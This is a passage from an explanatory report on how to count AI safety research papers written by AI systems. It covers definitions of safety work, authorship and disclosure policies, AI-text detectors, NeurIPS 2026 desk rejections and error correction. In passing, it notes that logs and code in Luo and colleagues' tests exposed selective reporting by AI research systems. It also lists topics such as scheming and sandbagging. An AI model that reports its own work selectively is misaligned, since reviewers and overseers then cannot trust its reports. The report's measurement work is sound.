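| Benchmarks that track capability | Only if safe use is the main subject | Depends on the stated subject | No |
| Position papers and agendas | Mostly no | Possibly | Test does not apply |

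Jailbreak papers, such as one by the AI system Zochi, are the easiest to classify. Robustness papers are harder. Ren and colleagues found that performance on naturally occurring difficult images had a correlation of 98 per cent with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered images had a correlation of −42 per cent. Of two robustness papers with similar abstracts, one could therefore count as safety research and the other not.

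Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has the largest effect on the total. It accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers in the LessWrong count, so excluding it would reduce that count by 28 per cent.

Position papers are arguments for a view or a programme of research. ETO's rules exclude research agendas and studies of safety research itself, and most policy work is unlikely to qualify under them. Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research would therefore probably not count. The LessWrong post has categories for policy and strategy, but they contain only 34 papers.

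### Work outside peer review

Much alignment research never reaches a conference. The LessWrong count includes only nine main-track papers on control (limiting the harm that a misaligned system could do) and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave). It includes 34 on scheming and deception from eight years of conferences, while the *Shallow Review* lists 13 on tests for deception, seven on scheming and nine on sandbagging (hiding one's abilities) from a single year, though some of these may overlap.

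Leaving out preprints lowers the total. It probably also lowers the AI-authored share, because anyone can post a low-effort AI-written preprint without passing peer review. Leaving out the Alignment Forum and LessWrong also lowers the total, but the effect on the share is unclear, partly because forums have their own rules on AI-written posts.

Laboratories also publish research on their own sites. For example, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog compares classifiers for finding dangerous weapons-related text in training data. Omitting such posts lowers the total and perhaps the AI-authored share, since laboratories have early access to the strongest systems. If they are included, a project that appears as a blog post, a preprint and a conference paper will count three times unless someone merges the entries.

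The units counted also differ between companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share of Anthropic's posts classified as safety fell over time, but the post suggests this may be only because the company began to publish more about its products.

Nobody outside the laboratories can count their internal work, and ETO says it has no way of knowing how much unpublished research exists. Omitting this work lowers the total, and probably lowers the AI-authored share more than any other omission does. The count would miss all of the roughly 1,500 mini-papers that Chen and colleagues' agents wrote. If companies publish less as their research becomes more automated, the public count could fall while automated safety research grows.

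ETO's data also omit articles published only in Chinese. Data for the most recent two years may be incomplete, which would make recent growth look slower than it is.

### A narrow or a broad definition?

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that some people in the field criticised the widening of "AI safety" beyond existential risk, while others welcomed it. The main argument for using a narrow definition in a count is that people should be able to agree on what it covers. When CSET researchers independently labelled 256 articles a second time under ETO's broad definition, the two sets of labels matched for 75 per cent of the articles. If each set marked a third of the articles as safety research, the labels would match for 56 per cent by chance.

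A narrow definition does not guarantee better agreement. The LessWrong post considered scoring papers by their relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes contradicted one another. A narrow definition should therefore be a list of topics, because it is easier to agree on whether a paper is about jailbreaks than on whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

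Such a list goes out of date. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on scheming and on monitoring grew from almost nothing. A list fixed in 2020 would have missed some of the growth. A broad definition is less likely to go out of date. It also answers part of Silva's objection that the narrow definition determines whose harm counts as a safety problem. In her count, 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

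The broad definition includes a lot of ordinary machine learning, such as robustness tests on image classifiers. AI systems may learn to produce this kind of work long before they can do useful alignment research. If they do, the broad count will rise early and mislead forecasters about the progress of automated safety research.

The narrow topic list is therefore the better main measure, with the broad count reported beside it. Whoever keeps the list should revise it on fixed dates and recount the earlier years each time. Much of the material for this is already public. The prompts and data behind the LessWrong post are available, and CSET publishes its safety classifier's labels for papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.

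## What authorship and disclosure rules reveal and hide

To apply the involvement threshold, an observer has to find out what AI did in each paper. The two obvious places to look are the author list and the authors' disclosure. Editors and conference organisers decide what may appear in both, and they wrote their rules mainly to settle who is responsible for a paper, so the rules are poorly suited to measuring how much of the work AI did.

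### Why editors refuse AI authors

A few early papers named AI systems as authors. *Pushing the Boundaries of Scientific Research with the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists four. In June 2022, the French preprint server HAL posted an essay co-written by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and a peer-reviewed journal later accepted it. That December, a preprint about medical education listed ChatGPT among its 12 authors. Editorials in *Nurse Education in Practice* and *Oncoscience* also listed it as a co-author.

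Editors soon prohibited this. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals and publishers, announced in February 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors. *Science* and *Nature* took the same position, according to *ChatGPT and large language models in academia*. *Nature* asked researchers who used large language models (LLMs) to say so in the methods or acknowledgements, while *Science* at first allowed no AI-generated text or figures. The Decoder reported that the machine-learning conference ICML prohibited LLM-written text in 2023, except as part of a paper's experimental analysis.

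The main reason for excluding AI from authorship is accountability. *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. If the data turn out to be false, somebody has to correct the paper and may face an inquiry.

COPE also argues that an AI tool cannot declare whether it has a conflict of interest, because it is not a legal entity. A conflict may still exist, and it could matter a good deal in safety research. If a company's model tests another of the company's models, readers would want to know, but a form that covers only the human authors' employers and funding might not reveal it.

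An AI system also cannot give the consent required of authors, who must approve the final version and sign the copyright terms, as the editors of the Brazilian public-health journal *Cadernos de Saúde Pública* point out in *Artificial intelligence and editorial process in CSP*. Adding a human co-author does not solve this, because every listed author must do both.

The Brazilian editors also argue that ChatGPT cannot be original, since it only recombines the most common information in its training data. Results such as Aristotle's solution of an Erdős problem have weakened this argument, but the arguments from accountability, conflicts of interest and consent do not depend on what AI can do. A system that outperformed every human scientist would still have no legal standing to sign a copyright form, so better AI gives editors no reason to lift the ban.

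### Why the byline count stays at zero

If a venue bans listing AI as an author and authors comply, its count of AI bylines will be zero whether AI wrote none of the papers or all of them. The count therefore can't measure automation at that venue.

The number of papers that list an AI as an author can rise only where the rules allow AI authors. A graph of bylines would show a handful of papers before the bans and then a jump in October 2025, when Agents4Science required AI authors. Forecasters would be wrong to read that jump as a sudden advance in AI, because the change in rules caused it.

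The same work can also have different bylines at different stages. *ChatGPT and large language models in academia* describes a case in which ChatGPT was listed as an author of the preprint but not of the published paper. Something similar could happen to papers from Agents4Science, whose organisers let authors submit the same work to other conferences and journals. A journal that bans AI authors would require the AI system's name to be removed before publication. Someone counting only papers in peer-reviewed journals would then miss a paper that originally listed an AI author. Byline counts are therefore least reliable for selective venues, which forecasters would most like to use.

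### What authors have to disclose

Disclosure could fill this gap, since most bodies that refuse AI authors still ask authors to disclose AI use. They differ in what authors must report and where.

ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. Authors have to describe their use of AI in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, ICMJE asks them to name the tool and its purpose. COPE asks for the same information in the methods section and applies the rule to writing, images, and data collection and analysis.

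In its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, asks authors to describe AI's part in the research in the methods section. It also asks them to add an "AI Use Declaration" at the end covering manuscript preparation, including copy-editing. Earlier in 2026, the publisher's *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* had exempted AI copy-editing.

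NeurIPS requires much less. In its handbook for the main track, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to describe agents and LLMs in the experimental section if they are an "important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". Authors need not mention spelling and grammar tools, editing help, or basic coding help. The handbook's example is a paper about using an LLM to guide a search. Suppose an agent chose the question, ran the experiments and wrote up a study of ordinary image classifiers. The method under study would contain no LLM, so the authors could reasonably conclude that the rule did not apply.

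ICLR has moved the other way, towards detailed reporting. For its 2026 conference, it required authors to disclose any use of an LLM, both in the paper and on the submission form. The organisers did not forbid research produced entirely by an LLM, but they required a human author to be accountable for it. When participants complained about a wave of apparently LLM-generated papers, the organisers repeated that authors must disclose LLM use and take responsibility for the results.

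For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* adds a mandatory section, which does not count towards the page limit, and a list of tasks. Authors must report LLM use for some of these tasks, while ICLR only recommends reporting it for others. The deadline for full papers was 16 September 2026, so authors have already had to write these sections.

| Body | May AI be an author? | Must authors disclose AI use? | What may authors leave out? | Possible penalty |
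|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE, 2023 | No | Yes, in the methods section | No exemption named | Authors are liable for breaches of publication ethics |
| ICMJE, 2026 | No | Yes, in the cover letter and the paper | No exemption named | Corrective action; in some cases a finding of misconduct |
| Springer Nature, 2026 | No | Yes, in the methods section and a declaration | Nothing, since copy-editing now counts | Referral to the publisher under its research integrity process |
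| NeurIPS, 2026 | No | Only for important, original or non-standard parts of the method | Editing and basic help with code | Loss of publication status for ethics violations |
| ICLR, 2026 | A human author is necessary | Yes, for any use | Nothing | Rejection without review |
| ICLR, 2027 | Authors take full responsibility | Yes, for listed research tasks | Drafting, editing, brainstorming and literature searches, among others | Possible rejection without review for falsehoods or plagiarism |

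### How much ICLR's new section can reveal

ICLR's task list comes closest to the stage-by-stage record needed for a count. Authors must report whether AI proposed or refined hypotheses, designed experiments or gave feedback on them, implemented methods, and interpreted results. These tasks closely match the first three stages at Agents4Science.

In ICLR's sample text, authors also list the required tasks for which they did not use AI. This is an improvement because it distinguishes not using AI from not reporting its use. If a NeurIPS paper doesn't mention AI, the authors may have used none, used it only in exempt ways, or broken the rule, and readers can't tell which.

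The largest gap is in the writing stage. ICLR only recommends that authors report using AI to draft parts of a paper, edit it or suggest its structure. A paper could therefore comply fully with the rules, and an observer still couldn't tell whether AI did most of every stage. AI's role in choosing the question may also go unrecorded, since ICLR also only recommends reporting its use for brainstorming and discovering research topics.

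Disclosures can also leave out how much of the work AI did. One researcher might ask a chatbot for comments on a finished experimental design, while another lets an agent design the whole experiment. Both could write that they used AI "to design or give feedback on experiments". On the four-tier scale from Agents4Science, the first might choose A, the most human tier, and the second D, the most automated. ICLR encourages authors to give more detail, but some will give more than others, so a count can't rely on it.

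The disclosed count is therefore not always an underestimate. A count of every paper whose authors report AI use at all stages will include papers whose authors only asked AI for feedback along the way. Developers of research systems also have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their systems did.

### When disclosure is risky

Authors have more reason to hide AI's role when it might count against them. The *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sort uses of AI by risk. Green uses, such as polishing language and cleaning data, are permitted. Amber uses, such as suggesting experimental approaches, are permitted if authors supervise the AI, verify its output and disclose its use. Red uses, such as passing off AI-generated hypotheses, analyses or conclusions as human work, are forbidden.

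Although that last rule, taken alone, seems to allow an openly AI-authored paper, the publisher also forbids authors to delegate their responsibility to AI and says that AI "must not determine conclusions". Its fuller guidance advises against using AI to write entire manuscripts or interpret data. Authors who honestly declared that AI did nearly everything would therefore come close to admitting a breach. They could instead understate AI's role, say nothing, or submit to another publisher. In each case, a count of disclosed AI-authored papers in Springer Nature's journals would miss the paper.

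Penalties for errors can also discourage disclosure. *ICML Addresses AI Challenges to Peer Review Integrity and LLM Policy Violations*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, lists a headline saying that the preprint server arXiv will ban authors for a year over unchecked AI-generated content. If that is accurate, the ban applies only to authors who fail to check the text, but some careful authors may still worry that admitting AI use would invite a closer search for mistakes.

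A simple formula separates the ways in which a disclosed count can miss papers:

D = N × c × h × t

N is the true number of AI-authored safety papers, and D is the number that an observer finds through disclosure. c is the share of the N papers in which the rules cover AI's part, h is the share of those papers whose authors report it honestly, and t is the share of the honest statements with enough detail to apply the involvement threshold. For simplicity, the formula leaves out papers that the observer counts by mistake. The numbers below are invented.

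| Situation | N | c | h | t | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow disclosure rule | 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Rule extended to all AI use | 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| More AI-authored papers, but authors fear disclosure | 250 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 25 |

From the first row to the second, the disclosed count rises by 150 per cent, although the number of AI-authored papers stays the same. From the second row to the third, the number of AI-authored papers rises by 150 per cent, but the disclosed count doesn't change.

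Disclosure rules are changing quickly enough to cause such errors. In 2026 Springer Nature began to require disclosure of copy-editing, while ICLR went from requiring authors to report all LLM use to only recommending that they report drafting. Reported use of AI for writing could therefore rise at the journals and fall at the conference even if researchers submitting to both used it in the same way. A forecaster comparing two years should first check whether the disclosure rule changed.

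### Comparing disclosed and estimated use

Researchers can find out how much AI use authors leave out by estimating it independently and comparing the estimate with what authors report. In an early attempt, *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)* trained a classifier to distinguish human-written introductions to scientific papers from ones that ChatGPT had generated or edited. It then applied the classifier to papers in ten journals from the open-access publisher MDPI and estimated undisclosed use of ChatGPT at about 1 per cent.

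The authors concluded that the great majority of scientists publishing in these journals were using ChatGPT responsibly. They suggested that disclosure requirements might be discouraging people from using it, and that journals should perhaps reconsider them. On this account, the rules reduced the use of AI, whereas the organisers of Agents4Science think the usual rules lead people to disclose less of their AI use.

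A measured rate of 1 per cent is weak evidence for either view. If the classifier wrongly flagged one human-written introduction in a hundred, the measured rate would be about the same even with no undisclosed use. Undisclosed use could also have been higher, since the classifier was less sensitive to smaller changes by ChatGPT. If it caught only a quarter of the affected introductions and had no false positives, the true rate would be 4 per cent. The study also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind the systems of 2026, so we can infer little about current practice from its low figure.

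Even a perfect classifier would leave open the main question of whether AI did the research, because it would detect only AI writing. If an agent had the idea and ran the experiments but a person wrote the introduction, the classifier would find nothing. If AI wrote up a person's research, the classifier would flag the text as AI-generated, although the paper was only AI-assisted.

The disclosure rules complicate the comparison further. Suppose that 20 per cent of a conference's papers contain a lot of AI-generated text but only 4 per cent of all its papers disclose it, leaving four fifths of the use undisclosed. At ICLR 2026 the missing disclosures would be violations, but authors need not disclose using AI for drafting at ICLR 2027 or for help with editing at NeurIPS. A large gap at those two conferences could therefore exist even if every author were honest.

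NeurIPS may have the data for a better comparison. In 2025 it told authors that they did not have to declare AI used only for writing, editing or formatting, but asked them to report it in a survey for statistical purposes. If the organisers published the survey totals next to the number of papers that mention such use, readers could see how much of this use goes undisclosed under the exemption. Authors who want to conceal AI's part might still lie in the survey, but they would have less reason to if their answers were confidential.

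### Responsibility and the incentive to hide

The organisers of Agents4Science object that the bans on AI authorship encourage researchers to hide AI's contribution. Editors reply that an author must take responsibility for the work, which an AI system cannot do.

The editors have the better argument about what counts as an author. Naming an AI system as an author would not help a reader who finds a serious error, and it could help the human authors shift the blame. The many unmatched references at Agents4Science show how much such papers need people who take responsibility for checking them.

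Authors can follow some authorship rules without hiding AI's work. ICLR's 2026 rules, for example, let a person take responsibility for research that an LLM produced, provided that the person discloses it. The incentive to hide AI's work comes mostly from authors' fear that reviewers will think less of the paper, and from rules that prohibit AI-led research itself. NeurIPS (2026) adopted such a rule for its position paper track, limiting AI to copy-editing and similar minor changes to the main text.

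We have little direct evidence of how often the byline ban leads authors to conceal AI work. The preprint that dropped ChatGPT from its author list is not clear evidence of concealment, because the published version may describe ChatGPT's role elsewhere. A conference could test for concealment by randomly assigning authors one of two submission forms, only one of which promises that reviewers will not see the disclosure. If authors given that promise reported much more AI work, fear of the reviewers would probably explain the difference.

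### Recording AI's part stage by stage

Several proposals would make disclosure more useful without listing AI systems as authors. In its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), the European Association of Science Editors (EASE) suggests a separate AI declaration section or a standard label with facts about the publication. It also wants each journal to monitor whether authors follow its AI policy and to report the results regularly. These reports would help observers estimate h, the share of authors who disclose honestly, which is the hardest term in the formula to measure from outside.

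Under the Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, journals may ask authors for their prompts and the AI's outputs, which authors can supply as supplementary files. These could reveal more than a declaration, just as logs and code helped expose selective reporting in Luo and colleagues' tests. But the amount of material is a drawback, since an agent that works for days may leave thousands of pages of logs.

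Disclosure rules usually cover what AI did, but Agents4Science asked the human co-authors to document their own contributions. This makes sense for papers near the top of the scale, where AI has done nearly everything, because a list of what people did is shorter than a list of what AI did and easier to check against a strict threshold. It also gives people a natural place to mention that they chose the topic or discarded most of the drafts.

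For counting, the most useful disclosure form would combine ICLR's list of tasks, including the statement of where authors did not use AI, with the four tiers from Agents4Science. Writing and the choice of question would have to move from the recommended list to the required one. The form should also ask how many drafts people considered. Authors would still estimate their own shares, but everyone submitting to a venue would answer the same questions.

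A conference track devoted to safety would be a good place to try this. The AAAI's *Journal Track* (2026) page lists a special track on AI alignment among the calls for the association's February 2027 conference in Montréal. The organisers of such a track have already decided which papers belong to the subject. If the track also had a full disclosure form, an observer could work out the AI-authored share of its papers without classifying thousands of unrelated ones.

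## Estimating AI authorship from the text

When authors say little about their use of AI, observers can look for signs of it in the writing. Some tools give each document a detector score, which estimates how much of the text AI generated. Statistical methods compare word frequencies across thousands of papers to estimate how common AI text is among them, without classifying individual papers.

### Scoring documents and counting words

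The most widely used classifier for this purpose is Pangram, a commercial product whose developers trained it on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, a free alternative, needs no such training. It compares how predictable a text is to different language models.

AI-text detectors respond to style. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) replaced passages in papers written before ChatGPT with versions written by 15 language models, then trained its own detectors to distinguish the replacements from the originals. It also had a language model judge whether the proofs were correct. The detectors flagged AI proofs judged correct almost as often as those judged incorrect, and flagged none of the human proofs judged incorrect. A high detector score is therefore not evidence that a paper's science is bad.

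Liang et al. (2025) estimate AI use across a whole body of papers. They treat a month's abstracts as a mixture of human and AI-modified text, in which the frequency of any word should be

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

where α is the share of AI-modified text. Suppose that a word appears in 2 per cent of human abstracts and 12 per cent of AI-modified ones. If it appears in 4 per cent of this month's abstracts, α is 20 per cent. The full method combines many words and finds the α that best fits them all. On test collections with a known share of AI text, its error stayed below 3.5 per cent.

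Kobak and colleagues measured how far the frequency of certain words had risen above its earlier trend, a method that requires no sample of AI text. They found signs of AI use in about 13.5 per cent of 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, applied a simple version of this method to the full text of journal articles. The share of articles containing "additionally" grew by at most 9 per cent a year between 2016 and 2022, then by 20 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024.

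For his highest estimate, Gray counted articles that contained at least two of eight words that AI favours. He found 1.58 million in 2024, compared with about 849,000 expected if the fastest earlier growth had continued. The surplus equals 12.2 per cent of that year's articles. Pairs of colour words, which AI has no reason to favour, showed no surplus. The same search in titles and abstracts alone gave only 1.4 per cent, because a short text is less likely to contain two of the words. Estimates from abstracts and from full papers are therefore not comparable.

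Word lists also go out of date. Gray notes that several words became less common from the spring of 2024, just after researchers publicised them as signs of AI text. Anyone still using the old list could have concluded that AI use was falling, even though other indicators still showed it rising.

### Estimates for computer science

Computer science has the highest published estimates of any field, and most AI safety papers belong to it. The United Nations University's *Adoption and Detection Overview* gives figures by field for September 2024, including 22.5 per cent for computer science and 12.9 per cent for statistics. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applies both kinds of method to arXiv papers up to 2025. *MELD* (2026), which presents another detector, reports monthly figures for the first half of 2026.

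| Texts | Method | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Word frequencies (Liang et al.) | 22.5% |
| Abstracts of research papers, 2025 | Word frequencies (Elazar and Antoniak) | 18.9% |
| Abstracts of research papers, 2025 | Pangram (Elazar and Antoniak) | 23.3% |
| Abstracts of reviews and position papers, 2025 | Word frequencies (Elazar and Antoniak) | 28.2% |
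| Abstracts of reviews and position papers, 2025 | Pangram (Elazar and Antoniak) | 43.3% |
| arXiv's artificial intelligence category, January 2026 | Detector (*MELD*) | 47% |
| arXiv's artificial intelligence category, June 2026 | Detector (*MELD*) | 30% |

Weighted by the number of papers of each type, the 2025 figures average about 20 per cent by word frequencies and 25 per cent by Pangram. Elazar and Antoniak had already corrected the word-frequency figures for false positives. In papers from before ChatGPT, the word-frequency method found AI text in 1.9 per cent of research papers and 13.1 per cent of reviews, while Pangram found none.

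People often write the rest of a paper whose abstract is AI-written. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 58 per cent of them. On this stricter test, the 2025 shares fall to 16 per cent for research papers and 26 per cent for reviews. These shares could be slightly low, because Elazar and Antoniak didn't check the full text of papers with unflagged abstracts.

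The fall from 47 to 30 per cent in early 2026 has at least two possible explanations. Authors may have left less AI text in their papers, or the detector may miss more of the text that newer models write. The detector's output alone can't distinguish between these, which is a serious weakness in a tool for tracking change over time.

### The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track

NeurIPS limited AI to minor edits in the writing of position papers but let authors use it in the underlying research. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The track's chairs argued that submitting AI text shifts the work of verifying it to reviewers.

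They then ran Pangram on the submissions. Pangram splits each paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's detector score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. A paper can score 100 per cent without being entirely AI-written, since a flagged window may also contain human sentences.

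Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2 per cent) scored 100 per cent. This surprised the chairs, so they ran the same test on papers from the previous year, from the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, and from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers.

| Papers | Score of 100% | Score of 90% or more | Score of 50% or more | Number of papers |
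|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| Position papers, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
| Evaluations and datasets, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| Evaluations and datasets, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 159 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 204 |

The evaluations-and-datasets rows matter most for counting safety papers, because new benchmarks are a common form of safety research. The share of these papers scoring at least 90 per cent rose from 0.8 to 9.3 per cent in a year, or from about 8 papers to about 93. Changes in disclosure rules can't explain this rise, because the chairs measured the text directly.

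A long window could be flagged because of a few AI-written sentences, so the chairs also tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. To see how much AI text the shorter windows would miss, they had ChatGPT generate ten position papers. With the default windows, all ten scored 100 per cent. With 100-word windows, seven scored at least 90 per cent, and with 50-word windows none did. The chairs chose 100 words as a compromise. This lowered the share of submissions scoring at least 90 per cent from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent, and the share scoring 100 per cent from 28.2 to 2.2 per cent.

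They also tested which kinds of AI use would trigger the detector. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 change it in different ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted changes such as proofreading and light copy-editing. It flagged the clearly forbidden cases, such as passages that AI wrote from a one-sentence plan or passages where AI changed the argument.

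The chairs combined the scores with other evidence to reach their decisions:

| Detector score | Further condition | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejection without review |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper rejected this way | 79 | Rejection without review |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejection without review |
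| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Request for evidence |

Authors could not, in ordinary circumstances, appeal the 178 rejections, which made up 18.4 per cent of submissions. For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June to supply a version history showing that they had developed the substance without AI, that AI's edits had added nothing substantive, and that people had checked the result. These 123 papers also made up 12.7 per cent of submissions, but they are a different group from the 12.7 per cent that scored at least 90.

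Most authors appear to have admitted to some AI use. With 100-word windows, about 605 papers scored at least 50 per cent, and just over 300 of those scored below 80. If the chairs applied the third condition to all of them, at most 22 had authors who denied using AI or declared nothing. The rest, over 90 per cent, had authors who declared some use, though they may have understated it.

### Were the rejections fair?

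According to Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated*, critics objected to the closed-source detector, its false positives and the circular reasoning behind its use. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* summarises the complaint of one rejected researcher, who ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and reported scores between 24 and 69 per cent. Even if those figures are right, they don't establish false positives, because outsiders don't know how the chairs wrote those papers. None of the scores alone would have led to rejection, but 69 per cent would have for an author who had declared no AI use.

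Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that ICLR refused to act on suspected AI-written peer reviews in 2025 based on detection tools alone, because the tools produce false positives. ICLR asked for further evidence, such as invented references. This was more cautious than the approach of the NeurIPS chairs, who rejected 77 papers based on a detection score alone.

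The study relied on audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, which would mean at most about one false positive among 969 human-written papers. Its own control group, 159 FAccT papers from 2022, is too small to confirm this. Pangram gave none of them a score of 50 per cent or more, but a true false-positive rate as high as 1.9 per cent would produce that result one time in 20. At that rate, 18 of 969 human-written papers would score at least 50 per cent. Confirming a rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 human-written papers with no false positives.

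Human text that AI has polished is harder to classify. Huang and colleagues' own detectors flagged between 17 and 42 per cent of human-written peer reviews that AI had polished, even at a threshold that almost never flagged purely human text. Pangram may do better, but the chairs tested it on only ten passages for each kind of editing. Requiring 80 or 90 per cent of a paper's windows to be flagged gives authors some protection against isolated errors.

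The evidence that AI wrote much of the text in this track is strong, since false positives can't plausibly account for a rise from 11.9 to 42.7 per cent in a year. The evidence that any one author used AI to write is weaker, but that matters less for a count because a few misclassified papers barely change the total.

### Correcting for detector error

If observers know how often a detector errs, they can correct the total without knowing which papers it got wrong. Let t be the true share of AI-written papers, r the recall (the share of those papers that the detector flags), and f the false-positive rate. The flagged share is then

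raw share = r × t + f × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

true share = (raw share − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Elazar and Antoniak used it for their word-frequency estimates, taking f from papers that predate ChatGPT and assuming the method missed nothing.

For the position papers, 12.7 per cent scored at least 90 per cent with 100-word windows. With the chairs' 70 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the true share is

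(0.127 − 0.001) / (0.70 − 0.001) = 0.18

or about 18 per cent. The recall comes from only ten test papers, however, of which seven reached the threshold. That result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the corrected share could lie between 14 and 36 per cent.

Other settings give very different answers:

| Window and threshold | Raw share | Recall on the ten papers | Corrected share |
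|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, score of 90% or more | 12.7% | 70% | 18% |
| Default, score of 100% | 28.2% | 100% | 28% |
| Default, score of 90% or more | 42.7% | 100% | 43% |

If every paper were written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, and the error rates were right, the three corrected shares should agree. The most likely reason they don't is that many papers mix human and AI text, and the longer windows count more of these papers as AI-written. The formula can correct a detector's errors only after someone decides how much AI text makes a paper AI-written.

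Recall also varies with the subject. Huang and colleagues ran passages by five leading models through the version of Pangram that the NeurIPS chairs had used. It flagged 58 per cent of the ordinary prose but only 13 per cent of the mathematical proofs. A count that used one recall figure for all safety papers would miss much of the AI writing in theoretical work. Each type of paper needs its own test set, with several hundred examples rather than ten.

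### Why AI text is not AI research

Because a detector measures only the writing, its score can mislead observers about who did the research. In a 2026 paper, for example, Huang and colleagues designed their own experiments and wrote most of the first draft of the main text, which Claude models then polished. Claude also drafted most of the appendix, so a detector might well flag parts of a study that people led.

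For Contaldi (2026), a study of how AI agents have affected arXiv submissions, an AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under the author's direction. If a human rewrites such a draft, which the NeurIPS rule would have allowed, its detector score will fall.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 safety papers shows how much this can distort a count, even with a detector that is always right about who wrote the text.

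| | AI-written text | Human-written text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI did most of the research | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| People did most of the research | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

A count based on the text gives 305 AI-authored papers, about three times the true number of 100. If half of the human-led papers use AI-written text the next year, the count rises to 530 even though AI does no more of the research.

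Contaldi expects detectors to be least reliable for work by AI agents, so he used submission counts and author lists instead. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17 per cent above trend, and the number of single-author mathematics papers rose by 70 per cent within a year. Both increases followed the release of models that can work alone for long periods, though timing alone can't establish the cause. The method helps little with safety papers, because submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category were already growing by 47 per cent a year and showed no further jump.

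### Looking for broken reasoning

*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of AI in how a paper's parts fit together. Its benchmark, SciSlopBench, pairs 390 AI-generated papers with human papers of the same type on the same problem. Of the AI papers, 247 came from Agents4Science and 143 from FARS, a system that turns a research idea into a finished paper.

Six measures record how often the connections in a paper break down:

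- No other section refers to a table, figure or section.
- Later sections repeat earlier sentences.
- Claims appear before anything that supports them.
- Citations stand alone, without comparison to other work.
- Diagrams of the method include material that doesn't help to explain it.
- The paper reports overall results without a single concrete example.

The combined score picked out the AI paper in 85.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 68.7 per cent for Binoculars, the best of the three text detectors tested, and 50 per cent for guessing. The comparison left out Pangram, and Binoculars is poor at detecting text from current models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it flagged under 1 per cent of passages by leading models at a false positive rate of one per thousand.

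A count also requires judging each paper alone, which is much harder than choosing between two. When Oh and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5 per cent of human papers, their combined score caught only 27 per cent of the AI papers, and Binoculars caught 24 per cent. Among 1,000 papers of which 100 were AI-generated, the combined score would flag about 27 of those and 45 human ones. The error correction could still give the right share on average, but with a margin of about 7 percentage points either side of 10 per cent. The first measure on the list did better alone, catching 65 per cent of the AI papers at the same false-positive rate.

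The benchmark may also measure quality as much as authorship. All the human papers passed review at leading venues, while most of the AI papers faced no comparable selection. Oh and colleagues found the same faults more often in papers that ICLR's reviewers rated poorly, including papers that predate language models capable of writing them. A count based on these faults could therefore misclassify careless human papers and well-reasoned AI papers. If AI systems learn to write better-argued papers, the count would fall as automated research improved.

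## Papers by autonomous systems that passed peer review

Some developers announce which papers their systems wrote, so readers don't have to guess AI's role from the text. These announcements are the best evidence so far that an AI system can take research from an idea to a paper that reviewers accept. But most of this evidence comes from the developers, who also choose which papers to submit and what to report about them.

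### How the AI Scientist-v2 writes a paper

The Japanese company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist-v2 with university researchers in Canada and Britain. The system passes work between existing language models. *The AI Scientist-v2* describes the steps:

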